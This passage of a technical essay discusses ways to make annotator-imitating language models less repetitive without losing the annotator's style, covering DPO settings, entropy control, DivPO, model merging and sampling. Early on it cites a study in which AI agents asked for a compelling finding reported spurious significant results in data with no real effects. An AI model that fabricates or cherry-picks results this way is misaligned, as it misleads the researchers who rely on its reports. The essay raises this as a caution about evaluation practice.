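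When diversity is reported as a check, developers have less reason to change the model and more reason to choose a measurement that makes it look diverse. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* points out that decoding tricks make output length very easy to control. Developers could use these tricks to shorten outputs, which tends to raise distinct-*n*. Other measures can favour longer texts, as *Diverse, not Short* found for stories. Researchers can also calculate many scores and report only the best. With 16 adapters and four scores, about three of the 64 comparisons would have a *p*-value below 0.05 by chance if no real differences existed.

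Automated analysis makes this kind of selection easier. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four leading AI agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no real effects, the agents reported significant results 54% to 98% of the time. Evaluators should therefore choose the scores, tokenisation, decoding method and sample sizes before they look at the test outputs, and publish the outputs so that others can calculate other scores.

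The current CAPO rule selects checkpoints by recognisability alone, so using diversity as well could prevent some narrowing. But choosing the most diverse checkpoint would favour models that avoid the annotator's real habits. The rule should instead favour the checkpoint whose diversity is closest to the annotator's, measured on development items. Adding diversity and recognisability into a single score is also risky, because a large gain in recognisability could outweigh a serious loss of diversity.

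A score used to select a model is no longer independent evidence about that model. If developers select checkpoints by unique-output ratio, they might choose a model that repeats one frame and changes only a noun, so the final report should also include a template rate. Chen and colleagues similarly describe Feature KL as a diagnostic and not a target for optimisation.

A reasonable compromise is to keep recognisability as the main criterion and use the diversity gap only to choose between checkpoints with similar recognisability. The ImiScores of CAPO's checkpoints often differ by less than the measurement uncertainty, so this rule could apply quite often. The full set of diversity scores on the test items would still be reported as a check. The diversity target should still depend on the model's purpose. *What Comes Next?* notes that some applications may call for more or less variation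 than people show. Someone who wants many plausible explanations for a dataset might prefer extra variety, but a researcher who wants to simulate a particular annotator should count it as an error.

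## Ways to keep the style and reduce the repetition

Researchers can try to reduce repetition by changing the training pairs, the training process, the model's weights, or the way the model generates text. Chen and colleagues have tried two such changes, label-matched pairs and earlier checkpoints, on models of individual annotators, but did not count repeated outputs for either. The other evidence comes from general-purpose models, which usually benefit from as much variety as quality allows. An annotator model needs only as much variety as the annotator shows, so a method that works well for general-purpose models could make its outputs too varied.

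### Choosing the rejected answers

Pairing only answers with the same label keeps the second stage from rewarding label habits. Looser rules usually raised ImiScore, sometimes above 1, so the same-label rule is the cautious choice. It does not specify which of the other annotators' answers to reject.

Chen and colleagues propose using same-label answers as the rejected answers when their embeddings are at an intermediate distance from the target annotator's, but they have not tested this. If the rejected answer is very different, the adapter may learn little beyond an obvious cue such as length. If it is nearly identical, training relies on trivial details. For example, if the target annotator writes "The context does not say who paid" and another writes "The context doesn't say who paid", the only difference is the contraction. The model then learns to avoid contractions and may also assign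 less probability to the words both answers share.

With four annotators, there are few possible rejected answers to choose from. The VariErr training set has 1,736 same-label pairs for 1,055 answers, or about 1.6 possible rejected answers for each. With 20 annotators who agreed as often as these four, each answer would have about 12.

A larger pool is also more likely to contain a near-duplicate of the target annotator. Suppose the target uses a certain opening for 40% of items and four other annotators each use it for 10%, a ratio of 4. If a near-duplicate who also uses it for 40% replaces one of the four, the others' average rises to 17.5% and the ratio falls to 2.3, which weakens the training signal for a real habit.

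Selecting pairs by distance would not correct this ratio. The distance between two answers is the same whichever one is chosen, so a rule that keeps only pairs within a fixed range of distances removes both orderings equally. The odds in the remaining pairs stay the same, and so does DPO's ideal solution, provided those pairs still connect all the answers. The rule could still help in a short run by training the model on more informative pairs. Leaving the near-duplicate person out of the pool would restore the ratio, but the model would not be trained to tell those two people apart.

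### Staying closer to the SFT model

A larger β brings the ideal solution closer to the SFT model and so reduces exaggeration. The usual drawback, noted in *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), is that the model also stays closer to a starting point that fits people's preferences less well. This should matter less for CAPO because its starting point already imitates the annotator. But Chen and colleagues list only β = 0.1 in their settings, so the effect of other values on annotator models is unknown.

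Results from annotator models give some support for stopping training earlier. The checkpoints with the lowest development loss usually matched the annotators' style better than later ones, with little or no drop in recognisability.

The SFT stage may offer more room for improvement, since each adapter is trained for five passes over the annotator's answers. Springer and colleagues studied general post-training and found that models that fitted the training data more closely produced less diverse stories, and that adding training examples reduced diversity further. Fewer passes might therefore preserve variety, but an undertrained adapter could fall back on the base model's generic style, in which case the variety would come from the base model rather than the annotator.

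### Raising entropy during training

Entropy-controlled DPO adds a second setting, α, which changes how strongly the objective rewards entropy. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, give the loss for one pair as

$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where}\quad h(y) = \alpha\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

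With α = 1, *h* is the same as *g* and this is ordinary DPO. Values above 1 raise entropy and values below 1 lower it. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on general preferences and sampled 25 answers to each of 200 prompts at temperature 1:

| α | Entropy | Self-BLEU | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.977 | 0.391 | 0.574 |
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 1.323 | 0.326 | 0.633 |
| 1.2 | 1.718 | 0.252 | 0.690 |

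Diversity increases with α on all three measures, but Omura and colleagues mostly recommend values slightly below 1, which improved accuracy. At α = 0.9, the score on school mathematics problems rose from 26.4% to 28.8%. On a multiple-choice test, a smaller α combined with a higher temperature gave more entropy at the same accuracy. An α above 1 therefore adds variety at a fixed temperature, but may not give the best balance of accuracy and diversity when the temperature can also change.

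Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, use an equivalent loss and show that it acts like a temperature for whole answers. Its ideal solution is

$$\pi^*_\alpha(y\mid x)\propto \pi^*_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)^{1/\alpha}.$$

This differs from raising β, as two cases show. In the first, the annotator uses phrasings A, B and C for 40%, 35% and 25% of explanations, and the others use them for 35%, 35% and 30%, as in the earlier example. In the second, everyone uses three phrasings in the same proportions, so there is nothing distinctive to learn. The SFT model is assumed to match the annotator exactly in both:

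| Ideal model | Distinctive habits (%) | Shared habits (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | 40, 35, 25 | 60, 30, 10 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 80, 18, 2 | 60, 30, 10 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 63, 28, 8 | 60, 30, 10 |
| Entropy-controlled, β = 0.1, α = 2 | 61, 29, 10 | 47, 33, 19 |

In the first case, doubling either β or α reduces the exaggeration by a similar amount. In the second, a larger β changes nothing, while α = 2 nearly doubles the use of the rarest phrasing. The ideal solution approaches the SFT model as β grows, but as α grows it approaches an even spread over all possible answers, including ones the annotator would never write.

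This flattening especially affects short stock answers. Suppose a model writes "Irrelevant." 40% of the time and each of ten full sentences 6% of the time. Setting α = 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales the results, which cuts "Irrelevant." to 21%. The full sentences gain because their combined 60% is split among many wordings. For the terse annotator, a high α could therefore remove the habit the model should imitate.

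No one appears to have tested entropy-controlled DPO on individual annotators. A cautious trial would raise β first and use α only if the model's range remained narrower than the annotator's.

### Preferring rarer answers

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes how the preference pairs are selected. For each prompt, Lanchantin and colleagues sample a pool of answers and score their quality. They pair the most unusual of the good answers, as the chosen response, with the most typical of the poor ones, as the rejected response. An answer can count as unusual if it is improbable under the model, uses infrequent words, or is picked by another language model as the most different.

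In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Before DivPO training, it chose the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time. Over 10,000 outputs, DivPO increased the share of unique attributes by up to 30.1% compared with the original model and 45.6% with ordinary DPO. The researchers also report a 74.6% increase in story diversity, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

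These are large gains, but the goal was variety itself. In the name experiment, every correctly formatted answer had the same reward, so DivPO could reject a good answer for being common. The same rule could reject "Irrelevant." on items where the terse annotator would have written it. DivPO also needs a pool of answers to each item, whereas CAPO has one from each person. The model could write the other candidates, but training would then depend on its own outputs and on a reliable way to score faithfulness to the annotator.

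Another approach is to train on preferences between whole sets of answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a list of answers with the same meaning but different wording as the chosen text, and a list of repetitive answers as the rejected text. For an annotator model, the chosen list could instead contain the person's real explanations of ten items, and the rejected list a more repetitive set written by the model. The chosen list would still include any repetition in the annotator's own writing. However, this method trains the model to write lists, and the benefit might not carry over to explanations written one at a time.

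Some variants of DPO also allow ties. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes these as a way to avoid forcing a winner when people like two answers about equally. CAPO could treat near-identical explanations as ties, so that it wouldn't train on a difference as small as a stray contraction. But a tie between clearly different explanations would remove the contrast that CAPO is meant to teach.

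### Changing the training data or combining models

Annotation-anchored training, which Springer and colleagues introduced in May 2026, tries to preserve the range of subjects that a model learned from its original training data. The "annotations" here are tags written by a language model, such as a text's topic or location, and have nothing to do with human annotators. The method has three stages:

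1. During the original training, the model learns from documents with tags placed before each passage.
2. During SFT, it sees the tags for each answer but learns only from the answer itself, so its way of choosing tags should stay much the same.
3. When generating, it first writes tags and then an answer that fits them.

The largest model tested had 2.5 billion parameters. Its stories had an average entropy of 8.30 over eight attributes, compared with 8.56 for the base model and 6.88 after ordinary SFT. The method therefore avoided about 85% of the drop in entropy. Average accuracy on nine standard tests was 62.3%, compared with 62.4% for ordinary SFT. When the model did not write tags before its stories, entropy was only 7.01.

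Anchoring is impractical for existing annotator models because it requires tags in the original training. When it started from an ordinary base model, it gave little more diversity than standard SFT. It also preserves the wrong range, because an annotator model should follow the range of its training answers. In a test on synthetic stories, ordinary SFT produced narrower topics when the training stories had narrower topics, and anchoring weakened this link.

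A modified version might suit annotators better. The tags could describe kinds of reasoning, such as pointing to missing information, and the model could learn both the tags and the explanations from the target annotator. Sampling a tag before generating each explanation might preserve rarer kinds of reasoning. With fewer than 300 answers per person, though, the model would have few examples of the rare tags. It could also still repeat one sentence frame within each kind of reasoning.

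Model merging needs no further training. In October 2026, Sumita and colleagues combined the lower layers of a post-trained model, which are closest to the input, with the upper layers of its base model. They tested every possible split in two 7-billion-parameter models, sampling ten outputs for each of 500 inputs per task. For almost every split, the merged model's outputs were more semantically diverse than the post-trained model's.

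To compare merging with temperature changes, they calculated the area covered by each method's combinations of diversity and quality. A larger area means a better trade-off. These are the results for translation, multiplied by 1,000:

| Model and diversity measure | Merging | Post-trained model, varied temperature | Base model, varied temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2, wording | 43.8 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
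| LLaMA 2, meaning | 17.6 | 7.7 | 7.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, wording | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, meaning | 11.5 | 0.0 | 12.0 |

Merging did better in most cases, but for Qwen 2.5 it was no better than sampling from the base model when diversity was measured by meaning. The zeros for the post-trained Qwen model probably occurred because the prompts were in plain text instead of the chat format it was trained on. Sumita and colleagues also warn that merged models may lose some of the safety behaviour learned in post-training.

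Merging an annotator's adapter with the original model would bring back that model's variety, including its generic phrases. It would make more sense to combine the CAPO and SFT versions of the same adapter, using CAPO's corrections in the lower layers and SFT's in the upper ones. Any variety this restored would come from a model trained on the annotator's own answers. The experiment would take little compute, but no one has published one, and the best split for general models may not preserve one person's style.

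### Sampling instead of always taking the likeliest word

The simplest change is to generate at temperature 1 instead of 0. This removes the repetition that greedy decoding adds, but it cannot correct proportions that training has exaggerated.

Raising the temperature above 1 is riskier. In Sumita and colleagues' tests, quality was fairly stable up to a temperature of 1 and then dropped sharply. When Slocum and colleagues generated 100 short stories about a doctor, the ordinary DPO model kept reusing the same name. A temperature of 1.4 added variety but also produced many non-words. Training with the equivalent of α = 2 added similar variety with much less damage to the text.

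Banayeeanzade and colleagues measured how much diversity different sampling methods could recover while keeping at least 80% of outputs valid. They tried a range of temperatures and cut-offs and reported the best result for each method:

| Method | Embedding diversity | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature alone | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Min-p (drops tokens far less probable than the top one) | 0.29 | 0.80 |
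| Top-k (keeps a fixed number of tokens) | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Ideal filter for the first two tokens | 0.40 | 0.69 |

The ideal filter kept only tokens that could lead to a valid answer, according to a language-model judge. It is practical only for research, because checking each token requires completing and judging a whole output. Its lead suggests that the model could still produce valid alternatives that ordinary sampling rarely reached. The embedding-diversity averages have spreads of 0.11 to 0.15, so the differences between closely ranked methods are uncertain.

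Drawing several samples per item shows more of the answers a model can write, but doesn't change how often it writes each one. Springer and colleagues also asked post-trained models to write several different stories in one response. This usually made the stories more diverse, though not as diverse as the base model's. Asking an annotator model for different explanations might also increase diversity, but it would encourage the model to avoid the annotator's usual wording.

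A more targeted method would be to generate several samples per item and choose one of each, so that the whole set repeats common phrases about as often as the annotator does. If the annotator wrote "Irrelevant." for 15% of training items, a similar share of the chosen samples could use it. The phrase would also need to appear on suitable items, since matching the overall rate is of little use otherwise. There are no published results for this method on annotator models either.

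### Checking where the new variety comes from

Researchers could tune each of these settings on the development items to match the annotator's diversity, but random wording can hide an exaggerated habit. A model might use one opening twice as often as the annotator does and still match the annotator's overall diversity by adding openings that the annotator never uses.

Feature KL would probably miss such additions because it does not compare phrases. A better check would be to count the model's openings that never occur in the annotator's training answers. The annotator will also use some new openings, so the same count on their own test answers gives a baseline. If 20 of the annotator's 100 test explanations begin in a new way and 45 of the model's 100 do, much of the model's variety probably comes from somewhere other than the annotator, even if the two sets have the same unique-output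 ratio.
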